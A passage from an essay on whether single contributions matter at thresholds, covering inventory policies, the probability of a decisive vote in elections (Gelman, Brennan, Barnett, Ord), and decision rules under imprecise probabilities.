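People who learn more about a threshold usually find that their acts matter less. In the bottom row of the table, Richard's customer has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of adding 5,000 shirts. If he could find out exactly how many other people would buy, he would almost always learn that his purchase adds nothing, but about once in 15,000 times he would learn that it adds 5,000. Averaged over both possibilities, his expected effect is still a third of a shirt. Budolfson therefore has to show that the person deciding has this information, not just that a well-informed person would probably find no effect.

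Hedden's doubts about industry experts apply here, especially since the relevant thresholds concern production over many years. He also considers whether Budolfson might mean objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. The economy probably isn't random in the way radioactive decay is, so the objective chance that a given purchase matters is either zero or one. Nobody knows which, and if the chance is one, the purchase's effect is far larger than average.

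### Stock that carries over

Richard carries over no shirts from one month to the next, and the count of sales that decides his next print run restarts at zero every month, so his customers always begin the same distance from the threshold. Many real businesses keep their unsold stock, which changes the result.

Inventory theorists have studied a simple rule for such businesses, which is to order a fixed quantity Q when stock, including anything already on order, falls to a fixed level r. Federgruen and Zheng, in *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing an Optimal (r, Q) Policy*, describe it as widely used in industry. Under standard assumptions, stock counted this way spends equal time, in the long run, at each of the Q levels from r + 1 to r + Q.

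*Analytic Results for the (Q,r) Policy*, a set of course notes from the University of Groningen, proves this for orders of three. Stock moves around a cycle of three levels. It ends the day where it began if the day's sales are a multiple of three, and moves one or two places around the cycle if they leave a remainder of one or two. The chances of these moves are the same from every level, so stock is at each level on a third of the days.

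Suppose instead that Richard's shirts are sturdier, and that he keeps 5,000 in reserve and prints another 5,000 whenever his stock falls to that level. A customer who doesn't know the current stock has a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering a print run of 5,000, so his purchase adds one shirt in expectation. This is true even if he knows Richard's rule and average sales, and even though the reserve is large, reliable and never used. In the original example, the expected effect is tiny because Richard clears out his stock every month and starts counting sales again from zero.

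### When the threshold and the total move together

A small example illustrates Hedden's worry about a producer who keeps sales well away from any threshold. Suppose the number of other contributors, K, is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the threshold, T, is equally likely to be 4, 5, 6 or 7. The table shows the gap, T − K, for each combination. One more contribution is pivotal only where the gap is one.

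| | T = 4 | T = 5 | T = 6 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| K = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| K = 3 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| K = 4 | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 |

If K and T are independent, all 16 combinations are equally likely, and the chance of being pivotal is 2 in 16, or 12.5 percent. Suppose instead that a manager always keeps the threshold three above the total. Then only the four combinations with that gap can occur, and nobody is ever pivotal, even though K and T, taken separately, are each as uncertain as before.

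High demand can also coincide with a low threshold. A heatwave, for example, raises demand for electricity and can weaken the equipment that supplies it. If the only possible values of (K, T) are (1, 6), (2, 7), (3, 4) and (4, 5), each equally likely, a contribution is pivotal half the time.

A correlation between sales and the threshold supports Budolfson only if it is very close to one. Suppose a customer knows neither Richard's sales nor his threshold. He uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5,000 for each, and expects the threshold to be 3,000 above sales. If the two are independent, a purchase adds an expected 0.26 shirts. With a correlation of 0.9, it adds 0.36, because the gap is less uncertain and sales are more likely to be near the threshold. With a correlation of 0.99, it adds only 0.0003.

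Such a close link would usually require someone who can observe both quantities, can adjust at least one of them in time, and has a reason to keep them apart. The seller of a single product may meet these conditions, but a market of independent producers has nobody in that role. McMullen and Halteman point out that the market's thresholds also shift with costs, such as the price of feed, which weakens any link with demand.

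Budolfson imagines a society of utilitarians where factory farmers build the buffer on purpose, raising and wasting extra animals so that no single purchase can make a difference. By making their business crueller, they would remove the utilitarian objection to buying from it. He thinks this is a problem for utilitarians whatever real markets are like.

One person's expected effect also depends on how a manager keeps away from the threshold. If Richard always printed 5,000 more shirts than he expected to sell, and based his forecast on recent sales, he would never come close to running out. But one extra sale every month would eventually lead him to print about one more shirt a month, so this policy doesn't make a regular buyer's effect negligible if the harm is production itself. The policy does protect against a failure such as a blackout. A power company that adds capacity as demand grows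 can keep any one user's effect on the risk of a blackout very small, although that user adds to the cost of the capacity.

Production can also correlate with purchases without responding to them. Isaacs and colleagues describe a predictor who studies a shopper's social media history and produces two chickens if he expects her to buy one, and one chicken if he doesn't. Purchases and production then rise and fall together, but the number of chickens is already fixed when she makes her choice. They use the case to show that their argument requires the number of purchases to be independent of how production would respond to them. Similarly, purchases would not affect production if a producer planned entirely from forecasts and never looked at sales.

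### Where each side is right

Budolfson is right, and Hedden agrees, that an argument from the average effect alone can't settle what one act does. The expected effect is negligible when there is one threshold in a known place and good records show that the total stays well short of it. It can also be negligible when somebody reliably keeps the total away from the threshold without passing contributions on. Hedden's case is stronger when there are many thresholds, stock carries over, or nobody knows the total to within the distance between thresholds. Large markets look much more like these cases than like Richard's basement, and the buffers Budolfson describes don't show otherwise.

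A single threshold in an uncertain place falls between these cases. The expected effect may be well below the average but still far from zero, and estimating it requires the probability of each size of gap.

Norcross, like Hedden, thinks that even a much reduced effect can determine what someone should do. He supposes that buying a chicken adds only a twentieth of a chicken. Since a factory-farmed chicken lives for about six weeks, the buyer would have to think his meal worth more than two days of its suffering. If a purchase added as little as it does at Richard's, he would have to think the meal worth more than about a fifth of a second of suffering.

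## What voting shows about the chance of tipping an outcome

An election between two candidates has one known threshold, so the only uncertainty is how other people will vote. Elections are the best-studied case of a single threshold because political scientists have spent decades estimating the chance that one vote changes the result, and they can check their methods against thousands of past elections.

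A vote is decisive if it breaks a tie or creates one, but even then it changes your candidate's chance of winning by only 50 percentage points. If an even number of other people vote and they split equally, your vote raises that chance from 50% to 100%, because a coin toss would otherwise have settled the tie. If the number is odd and your candidate is one vote behind, your vote creates a tie and raises the chance from zero to 50%.

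### Voters as coins

The oldest estimates and John Banzhaf's 1960s measure of voting power use a model of random voting, in which every voter tosses a fair coin. The number of heads in n tosses has a standard deviation of half the square root of n, so the totals cluster closely around an even split. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, put the resulting chance of a decisive vote at about 0.8 divided by the square root of n. With a million other voters, that is about 1 in 1,250, much larger than one in a million.

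The philosopher Jason Brennan reached the opposite conclusion with almost the same model. In his 2011 book *The Ethics of Voting*, he imagines a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. There are 122,293,322 voters, as in the 2004 US presidential election, and each has a 50.5 percent chance of supporting her. Brennan calculates that a vote for her is worth $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰, because the chance that it decides the election is less than 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹. Zach Barnett points out in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) that the same vote is worth more than a million dollars if each voter's chance of supporting her is exactly 50 percent.

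Half a percentage point matters this much because the model leaves almost no uncertainty about the candidate's vote share. With 122 million independent tosses, the standard deviation of her total is about 5,500 votes, or 0.0045 of a percentage point. If each toss has a 50.5 percent chance of favoring her, her expected total is 611,000 votes above half, which is more than 110 standard deviations from a tie. In Banzhaf's version, the distribution is just as narrow but centered on a tie.

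Barnett points out that Brennan's version also makes it virtually certain that the candidate will get between 50.4 and 50.6 percent of the vote, although no pollster can predict a result that closely. It gives her opponent, who is only one point behind, about the same chance of winning or tying as a one-in-a-million event has of happening 442 times in a row, which nobody would accept as a realistic estimate.

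The table keeps Brennan's electorate and the candidate's expected share of 50.5 percent, but varies the width of the bell curve for the uncertainty about her share.

| Standard deviation of her share | Chance that she loses | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0045 points (random voting) | less than 1 in 10²⁶⁵² | less than 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹ |
| 0.1 points | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 82 billion |
| 0.5 points | 16% | 1 in 2.5 million |
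| 1 point | 31% | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 2 points | 40% | 1 in 6.3 million |
| 5 points | 46% | 1 in 15 million |

As with the T-shirt seller, the chance is highest when the standard deviation equals the distance to the threshold, and it falls slowly as the standard deviation grows beyond that. Anyone who gives the opponent a realistic chance of winning will put the chance of a tie at one in millions.

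### What real elections look like

If voters behaved like independent coin flips, an electorate four times as large would have percentage margins half as wide. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested this using US presidential results by state from 1960 to 2000, elections to Congress and state legislatures, and European national elections. They fitted curves in which the margin is proportional to the number of voters raised to some power, which would be −0.5 under the coin-flip model. The best fit for the presidential results was −0.16, and in every other set of elections the power was also closer to zero than to −0.5, so margins were only slightly narrower in large elections than in small ones.

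The reason is that a recession or a scandal shifts many voters in a region or country together, and adding more voters doesn't average the shift away. To check this explanation, Gelman and colleagues took presidential votes by congressional district and removed each year's national swing. They then randomly shuffled the districts into imaginary states, which removed the regional and state swings too. In the shuffled data, the best-fitting power was −0.494, almost exactly what the coin model predicts.

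If the uncertainty about a candidate's share doesn't shrink as the electorate grows, the chance of a tie has a simple form. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, write it as

P(tie) ≈ f(0.5)/n

where f is the probability density of the candidate's share, or the height of the forecast curve, at one half. Possible shares are 1/n apart, so each has a probability of about the height of the curve times 1/n. Doubling the electorate halves the chance of a tie. If the number of people affected by the result doubles too, the expected effect of a vote stays the same.

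The same article shows how to estimate the chance of a tie from close elections. There were 20,597 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992.

| Margin | Elections | Elections per vote of margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 votes | 6 | 0.60 |
| Fewer than 100 votes | 49 | 0.49 |
| Fewer than 500 votes | 293 | 0.59 |
| Fewer than 1,000 votes | 585 | 0.59 |

The last column hardly changes, so margins near zero are about as common as margins of several hundred votes. Gelman, King and Boscardin infer that one vote would be decisive in about 0.5 of the 20,597 elections, or roughly 1 in 41,000, averaged over safe and close seats.

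Recounts and lawsuits after a close election spread the jump in a candidate's chance of winning over a range of vote totals, but they don't remove it. This answers the common objection, which Brennan also raises, that a single vote never decides a large election because a close result leads to recounts and lawsuits. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning the dispute rises steadily from zero to one over a range of 1,000 votes. A vote within that range raises her chance by only one in a thousand, but the total is a thousand times more likely to fall somewhere in the range than on one exact number. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi prove that the chance of one vote changing the outcome is still f(0.5)/n, provided that the disputed range is narrow compared with the uncertainty about the result.

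### Estimates for American presidential elections

In American presidential elections, nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state, so a citizen's vote matters only if the state is tied and the national race is close enough for that state to decide the outcome. A week before the 2008 election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated both chances from polls and state forecasts and multiplied them. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, while voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had a chance of about 1 in 10 million. Around 130 million people voted, so the average chance was roughly 2/n, where n is the number of voters.

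The chance varies widely by state and election year. The 1998 article puts it as high as 1 in 1.5 million for some small states in close years, such as Nevada in 1960, and below 1 in 100 million everywhere in a landslide year such as 1972. Voters in Utah have almost no chance of tipping the election, because if a state that Republican were tied, the Democrat would already have won easily elsewhere. The probability that Utah decides the election therefore has to be calculated on the assumption that Utah is tied. Multiplying separate estimates of the chance that Utah is tied and the chance that it decides the election would ignore that states' votes shift together.

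Eric Neyman's *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (2024) puts the chance that one vote changes the outcome at 1 in 3 million in Pennsylvania and 1 in 6 million in a typical swing state. Both are far below 1 in 100,000, even though some recent presidential elections would have gone the other way if fewer than 100,000 votes had changed. Neyman explains that nobody knows before an election that the margin will be so small, so the estimate has to allow for wider margins. A week before the vote, when the race was still close and Pennsylvania still looked pivotal, his figure had risen to about 1 in 1 million.

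One reader who made a similar estimate later admitted that he had mistakenly taken "the election is a toss-up" to mean that the result would be close. An election with even odds can also end in a large win for either side, in which case a single vote would be much less likely to matter. The same mistake is easy to make with any threshold.

Gelman dismissed figures like Brennan's as innumerate. Brennan replied in *On the Probability of Being Decisive* (2012), on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. He had taken his formula from a 1993 book by Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, and he thought Gelman held a minority view and hadn't shown where the formula went wrong. He also said that his own book didn't depend on the formula. If votes matter a great deal, his argument that nobody has a duty to vote is weaker, but his argument that people who vote must do it well is stronger. In *It's EA to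 Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), on the same blog, he still called the best way to calculate the chance of a decisive vote an open question.

People can reasonably disagree about the right forecast for a particular election, but the coin model isn't a credible way to make one. Both of Gelman's earlier articles explained that real vote shares vary far more than independent tosses allow.

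### A lower limit from two numbers

The philosopher Toby Ord found a lower bound on the chance that one vote decides an election. Andrew Gelman's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) presents the result. Calculating the bound requires only the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning, rather than a detailed forecast, if the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak.

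Suppose the number of other voters, n, is even, and let p be the underdog's chance of winning without your vote.

1. List the possible totals for one candidate from 0 to n. The tie is in the middle, at n/2, with n/2 totals on each side.
2. Because there is only one peak, at least one side doesn't contain it. On that side, totals never become more likely as they get further from the tie, so none is more likely than the tie itself.
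3. That side has a total probability of at least p. If the underdog wins there, the probability is p. If the favourite wins there, it is at least as large.
4. A probability of at least p is therefore shared among n/2 totals, none of which is more likely than the tie. The tie must have a probability of at least p divided by n/2.

This gives

P(decisive) ≥ 2p/n

If the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning, the limit is 1 in 5n. With a million other voters, that is 1 in 5 million, because the 10 percent chance is spread over 500,000 vote totals. The limit is 1 in n if the underdog has a 50 percent chance, and 1 in 50n if the underdog has a 1 percent chance.

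Some proposals need more than a simple majority. If a proposal needs a share m of the n votes, with m at least one half, the longer side of the list has about nm totals. The peak might be on the shorter side, so the lower limit becomes p/(nm). If a proposal needs two thirds of 900 votes and the less likely result has a 10 percent chance, one vote has at least a 1 in 6,000 chance of being decisive.

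The true chance is usually much higher than Ord's limit, because the limit holds even for an absurd forecast in which the underdog, if he wins, is as likely to get every vote as to win by one. In the table above, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of a tie is about 24 times the limit.

One objection from readers of Gelman's post was that no theorem can guarantee a chance of 1/n. A voter who discovers that a foreign government controls the voting machines should think his vote has no chance of mattering, even if the polls are close. Gelman gives a simpler example. California has about 20 million voters, but the chance of a tied presidential vote there is far below 1 in 20 million. Ord's limit allows for this because it shrinks with the underdog's chance of winning, which is tiny in California. His argument doesn't apply to the rigged machines, because other people's votes no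 longer determine the winner.

The other objection was that the result only restates the probabilities a person started with. In a sense, this is true of any proof. Hardly anyone has a direct opinion about the probability of an exact tie, but many people have a reasonable opinion about whether the underdog could win. Ord's argument shows that someone can't give the underdog a 10 percent chance, expect a single peak, and also think that a decisive vote is a thousand times less likely than 1/n.

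### When a vote is worth its cost

Barnett uses a similar argument to defend voting on the basis of its results. He considers a voter who wants what is best for the public, counting everyone equally. Let N be the number of citizens, b the average benefit per citizen of electing the better candidate, c the cost of voting and d the chance of a decisive vote. Since a decisive vote is worth half an election, the expected benefit is ½ × b × N × d. Barnett shows that this is greater than c if two conditions hold:

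- The stakes condition is that b is more than twice c.
- The chances condition is that d is at least 1/N.

If d is at least 1/N, the Ns cancel and the expected benefit is at least b/2, which is more than c under the stakes condition. To show that the stakes can be high enough, Barnett notes that the US government collects about $10,000 in taxes per citizen each year. If one candidate would spend it 5 percent more efficiently, the difference is worth $500 per citizen.

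For the chances condition, Barnett assumes that the underdog has at least a 10 percent chance of winning. He also assumes that the favourite is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as any particular smaller share, which is weaker than requiring the forecast to have a single peak. Finally, he assumes that if the favourite fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that she comes within ten points of her opponent. In US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, he counted 12 in which the leader in the polls lost, and in 11 of them the margin was within ten points.

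With a million other voters, these assumptions give the favourite at least a 5 percent chance of getting between 45 and 50 percent of the vote. That range contains 50,000 totals, and a tie is at least as likely as any other. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 5 percent divided by 50,000, or one in a million. In general, if u is the chance of an upset, d is at least 10u/N. This is five times Ord's limit because Barnett assumes that half of the chance of an upset falls in a tenth of the range from 0 to 50 percent. On Brennan's figures, a chance of 1/N makes a vote worth about $135.

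Barnett uses an example from Parfit to argue against the view that anyone may ignore a chance of one in a hundred million. If the engineers who design nuclear reactors ignored every one-in-a-million daily risk of a component causing a disaster, one would soon happen, because there are many components, reactors and days.

The stakes condition is easier to attack. Brennan complains in his 2020 post that people who call voting an effective way to do good often make up how much better one candidate is than another instead of measuring it. A voter may also be wrong about which candidate is better. If the voter has a 60 percent chance of being right, and a wrong choice would do as much harm as a right one would do good, the expected benefit of the vote is a fifth of what it would be if the voter were certain to be right. At 50 percent, the expected benefit is zero, however likely the vote is to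 be decisive.

### Forecasts with two peaks

Liron and Enoch (2023) dispute Barnett's assumption about the shape of the forecast in their published reply, *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker than It May Seem*. They accept that the stakes condition holds for many elections and that most upsets are narrow, but they describe four situations in which a favourite polling at 52 percent might be more likely to get 48 percent of the vote than 50.

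In one case, pollsters may not have solved a known problem in reaching some group of voters, and the polls would then be wrong by four points. In another, a terrorist attack just before the election would move 4 percent of voters to her opponent. In a third, 4 percent of voters follow a guru who might change his mind. In all three cases, the forecast has one peak at 52 percent and another at 48, with a dip at the tie. In the fourth, the polls change the result because the opponent represents a minority that seldom votes but turns out in large numbers on news that he could win.

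Liron and Enoch find support for such effects in research on polling, including studies of the 2016 US presidential election, when some polls reached too few white voters without college degrees. They also cite Nate Silver's forecast for the 2014 Senate elections, in which 52 Republican seats was the most likely result, but 49 or 50 was more likely than 51. That example is weaker than it looks because it concerns seats won across many states, not votes in one contest. Liron and Enoch don't claim to know how often forecasts have two peaks.

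A second peak also doesn't matter unless both peaks are narrow. Suppose the favourite will get about 52 percent in one scenario and about 48 percent in the other, with a bell curve of further uncertainty around each. Both are 2 points from a tie, so the chance of a tie is the same whichever scenario is more likely. If the further uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2 points, the two peaks merge into one and the chance of a tie is about 12/n. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the chance is 5.4/n. It falls below 1/n only at about 0.7 points, and at 0.5 points it is 1 in 37n. Sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points in a poll of 1,000 people, and 0.5 points in an average of ten such polls. Late decisions and turnout add more uncertainty. A dip between the peaks could be deep enough to overturn Barnett's conclusion, but a four-point difference between scenarios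 isn't enough to produce one.

Barnett suggested in correspondence that even if such dips exist, voters rarely know about them. Someone who thinks there could just as well be a peak as a dip at 50 percent can average over the possibilities, but only if they can put a probability on each possible shape. Liron and Enoch tentatively reply that uncertainty about the shape of a probability distribution may be of a different kind, which shouldn't simply go into the same average. They add that voters sometimes have specific information about their own election.

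### From elections to other thresholds

Ord's argument doesn't depend on anything peculiar to voting. For any single threshold, a contribution is pivotal if the gap is exactly one. Suppose that if the others fall short, the gap can take U different values, from 1 upwards, and that if they reach the threshold without you, it can take L values, from 0 downwards. If the distribution of the gap has one peak, then

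P(pivotal) ≥ the smaller of P(short)/U and P(reached)/L

The proof is the same. If the peak is among the totals that reach the threshold, no shortfall is more likely than falling one short, so the U shortfalls together are at most U times as likely as falling one short. If the peak is among the shortfalls, the same reasoning applies to the L totals that reach the threshold. For a tie-breaking vote, U and L are both about n/2, which gives Ord's limit.

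Suppose a town is piling up sandbags against a flood, and other residents will lay 40,000 bags. There is a 20 percent chance that this is too few, by up to 10,000 bags, and an 80 percent chance that it is enough, with up to 20,000 to spare. One more bag has at least a 1 in 50,000 chance of keeping the water out, which is the smaller of 20 percent divided by 10,000 and 80 percent divided by 20,000. If the flood would kill 50 people, the extra bag saves at least 0.001 lives in expectation. If the 40,000 bags succeed, they save an average of 0.00125 lives each, which isn't much more.

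This limit is useful only if both outcomes have a real chance of happening. The T-shirt seller's customers had only about a one in a billion chance of reaching the next print run, so the limit there is correctly close to zero. The gap also needs a finite range, because a 20 percent chance of failure spread over an unlimited range of shortfalls can leave any particular shortfall with almost no probability. Barnett's assumption about narrow upsets suggests a replacement for the finite range. It is enough to know there is some chance of missing the threshold by no more than a stated amount, on whichever side lies away from the peak.

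The third condition, a single peak, can fail badly outside elections. Suppose a dam sits upstream of the town. If it holds, 20,000 bags will be plenty, and if it breaks, 200,000 won't be enough. Both outcomes may be quite likely, but with 40,000 bags already in place, another one makes almost no difference. An election is unlikely to have such widely separated peaks because there are usually polls, but a disaster might have them if its difficulty depends on one fact that nobody can yet establish.

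Elections make the gap easier to estimate in other ways too. The law fixes the threshold, so only the total is uncertain. Every vote counts the same, so n is easy to define. In a one-off catastrophe, the threshold may be unknown, and contributions may differ so much in size that the number of contributors is a poor guide to the range of the gap. Some contributions may even move the total in the wrong direction.

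Election forecasters can also find out when they are wrong, which Gelman, King and Boscardin regard as the main advantage of their method over purely mathematical models. They mention space shuttle safety and DNA matching as other fields where assuming independence has led to mistaken probabilities. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against 20,597 earlier cases. The closest substitute would be records of near misses, which researchers have used to estimate the frequency of rare accidents, as Gelman and colleagues note. But while a margin of 400 votes shows how close an election was, it is often hard to say how close an averted disaster came to happening, or how much more effort a worse one would have taken to prevent.

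## The view that the threshold's location has no single probability

Without records like those election forecasters have, it is hard to estimate the probability that the gap is exactly one. Some philosophers think that no single probability is the right one to have for a threshold no one has ever come near.

Suppose people can prevent a catastrophe only by doing enough work in advance, and all they know is that the threshold is somewhere between 1,000 and a billion days of work. Others will do 7,000 days, and someone is deciding whether to add one more. He might treat every number of days in that range as equally likely to be the threshold. Or he might spread his probability evenly over the logarithm of the number, which makes a threshold between 1,000 and 10,000 days as likely as one between 100 million and a billion. He could also consider the fraction of the required work done in one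 day, which is one divided by the threshold, and treat all values of that fraction as equally likely.

| Even spread over | Chance that one more day is pivotal | Chance that 7,000 days are already enough |
|---|---|---|
| Days needed | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0006% |
| Logarithm of days needed | 1 in 97,000 | 14% |
| Fraction of the job done in a day | 1 in 49,000 | 86% |

The rows give very different probabilities, though each looks like a way of having no opinion about the threshold. The extra day is about 10,000 times more likely to be pivotal in the second row than in the first, and the catastrophe is nearly certain in the first row but unlikely in the third.

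The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes Jacob Chandler's general version of the problem. If you know only that a quantity X lies within certain limits, you should treat equal intervals of X alike. You then know just as little about 1/X, so you should treat equal intervals of 1/X alike too. No single probability function can do both, because a distribution that is even over X is uneven over 1/X. Climate scientists face this problem with ice in clouds, because the time ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the speed at which it falls.

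### Sets of probability functions

Chandler's two conditions are compatible if a set of probability functions represents the person's beliefs. Philosophers call this having imprecise credences. James Joyce, one of the view's main defenders, compares the set to a committee. Each function is one member's opinion, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. When new evidence arrives, each member updates in the ordinary way.

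Joyce argues for such sets by distinguishing the balance of evidence from its weight. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses should put the chance of heads near 50 percent. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias might also say 50 percent, since he has no more reason to expect heads than tails, but he has no evidence for that number. Imprecise credences let him use a range from 0 to 100 percent instead. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference in evidence already shows in how the two people learn, because one more toss should hardly change the first person's estimate but should change the second's a lot. But this difference in learning gives neither of them a reason to prefer betting on the familiar coin, and many people do prefer it.

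Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues against imprecise credences but gives one of the best examples in their favour. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems unjustified, and thinking faster wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't support an exact figure.

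The person deciding about a day's work is in a similar position. Suppose he rejects the third row of the table because he can't believe that 7,000 days are very probably enough, but he has no reason to choose between the first two rows or any weighted mixture of them. For him, the chance of being pivotal then ranges from 1 in a billion to roughly 1 in 100,000.

### Three rules for one choice

Let the day's work cost 1 unit and let preventing the catastrophe be worth 1,000,000. The expected benefit of the work is between 0.001 and 10. With a single probability the choice would be easy, because the work is worth its cost if the chance of being pivotal is above 1 in a million. Here that figure falls inside the range, so he needs some other rule. Three are common:

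- Maximality rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every function in the set.
- E-admissibility permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one function.
- Maximin chooses the option whose worst expected value is highest.

If his only choices are to work or stay at home, maximality and E-admissibility both let him do either. These two rules always agree when there are only two options, as Troffaes (2018) points out in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. Maximin requires him to stay at home because he loses nothing there, while the expected value of working could be as low as −0.999.

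With a third option, each of the three rules selects a different choice. Suppose he can also work half a day, which has half the chance of being pivotal but costs 0.6 because he still has to travel. The table gives expected benefit minus cost.

| Option | Chance of 1 in 1 billion | Chance of 1 in 1 million | Chance of 1 in 100,000 | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three |
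| Half a day | −0.5995 | −0.1 | 4.4 | Maximality only |
| Full day | −0.999 | 0 | 9 | Maximality and E-admissibility |

The chances in the headings are for a full day. E-admissibility excludes half a day because it is never the best option. Maximality permits it because it is better than staying at home at the high end of the range and better than a full day at the low end.

This is an odd thing to permit, because he could toss a fair coin to decide between a full day and staying at home, which would be better than half a day by 0.1 under every function. Troffaes uses a similar argument for E-admissibility, and the two rules again permit the same options once options chosen at random are allowed. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, accepts that maximality's main fault is permitting options that are best under no function. He still finds the rule too plausible to dismiss, partly because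 it never creates a preference where the functions rank the options differently.

Maximin can also require an option that E-admissibility forbids. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. The options are a bet that pays 1 if an event happens, a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't, and a sure payment of 0.4. If the event's probability could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent, each bet's expected payoff could be as low as 0.25, so maximin requires the sure payment. But at every probability in that range, at least one of the bets has an expected payoff of 0.5 or more, so the sure payment is never best.

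Maximin compares worst totals, so it also depends on harm that the person can't affect. The other two rules compare options under one function at a time, so any harm that happens either way cancels out. This difference doesn't matter in the example, because the function with the lowest chance of being pivotal also gives the highest chance of catastrophe. But suppose he is undecided between two different views, one on which the others have almost certainly done enough, and another on which the threshold is equally likely to be any of the next 100,000 days, so the catastrophe is certain without more work. The worst total comes from the second view whatever he does, and on that view his day has an expected benefit of 10, so maximin requires him to work. A person who follows maximin will therefore give up if his worst view is that the task is hopeless, but will carry on if it is that the goal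 is some way off but still within reach.

Being permitted to work or stay at home is different from being indifferent between them. If he were indifferent, any small saving would settle the matter. But with his range of probabilities, halving the cost of a day's work only moves the break-even chance to 1 in 2 million, which is still inside the range, so maximality still permits both.

### The group and its members

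Now suppose 100,000 people can each contribute once, at a cost of 1 each, and everyone knows that the threshold is somewhere from 1 to 100,000 contributions. If nobody contributes, the catastrophe happens, and if everybody does, it doesn't. It is therefore better by 1,000,000 − 100,000 = 900,000 if everybody contributes than if nobody does. This figure is the same under every function in the set, because each of them satisfies

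P(T = 1) + P(T = 2) + … + P(T = N) = 1

where T is the threshold and N is the size of the group. But a member who knows that K others will contribute needs a single term of this sum, P(T = K + 1), which can be large under one function and tiny under another.

The next table gives the expected benefit of one contribution under three probability functions. The first makes all thresholds equally likely. The second makes a threshold's probability proportional to 1/T, which spreads probability almost evenly over the logarithm of T and favours low thresholds. The third mirrors the second and so favours high thresholds.

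| Others who contribute | All thresholds equally likely | Low thresholds favoured | High thresholds favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 82,700 | 0.83 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 90,000 | 10 | 0.92 | 8.27 |
| 99,999 | 10 | 0.83 | 82,700 |
| Average over 0 to 99,999 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If 90,000 others contribute, one more contribution does less good under the second function than the member gives up to make it, so maximality and E-admissibility permit the member to stay out. Both rules also permit staying out if nobody else contributes, because the same is then true under the third function. All 100,000 people could therefore stay out without breaking either rule, although it would be better under every function if they all contributed.

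This seems to give each member a reason to ask what the group should do and then do their part. It is a good reason for a government or an organisation that can bind its members. Such a body can compare everyone contributing with nobody contributing, and can tell which is better without knowing where the threshold is. A member who can help set up a binding agreement has the same reason to do so, provided the agreement is likely to hold.

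It is a much weaker reason for someone acting alone. His choice doesn't move the group from no contributions to 100,000, and if he credits himself with a share of the 900,000, he repeats the mistake of Parfit's fifth rescuer. The group also can't be certain how many people should contribute. If low thresholds are favoured, contributions beyond about the 82,700th are not worth making in expectation, but if all thresholds are equally likely, every contribution is worth making. So the group's choice between 82,700 and 100,000 contributors is as unclear as the individual's choice.

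The difficulty can also arise when credences are precise. A person who held only the third function and was sure that nobody else would contribute would also stay out. He needs some assurance about what the others will do, and a group of people with precise probabilities could need it just as much.

Doubt about the threshold doesn't affect a member's expected benefit if he treats every number of other contributors from 0 to 99,999 as equally likely, whatever the threshold. His expected benefit is then the average in the bottom row, which is 10 under every function. The doubt matters again if he has some idea of how many others will contribute, or if his credences about that are also imprecise.

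### Elga's argument for a single probability

One person can also lose a certain gain by making his choices separately. Elga imagines two bets on some claim H, offered one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. If your probability for H ranges from 10 to 80 percent, the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. If you consider the bets one at a time, maximality and E-admissibility allow you to refuse each one, and maximin requires you to. Elga thinks that refusing both would be plainly irrational, since you know in advance that you will be offered both and that your opinion about H won't change.

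Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. One is to bet as if your probability were the midpoint of the range, in this case 45 percent. That prevents you from refusing both bets, but it also makes you value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, he argues, it is also too vague to support an exact price.

With thresholds, the midpoint has the further problem that it depends on the scale. On a linear scale, halfway between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 200,000, which gives a day's work an expected benefit of 5. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point is 1 in 10 million, and the expected benefit is only 0.1. The work is worth doing only if its expected benefit exceeds 1, so the person again has to choose between the two scales.

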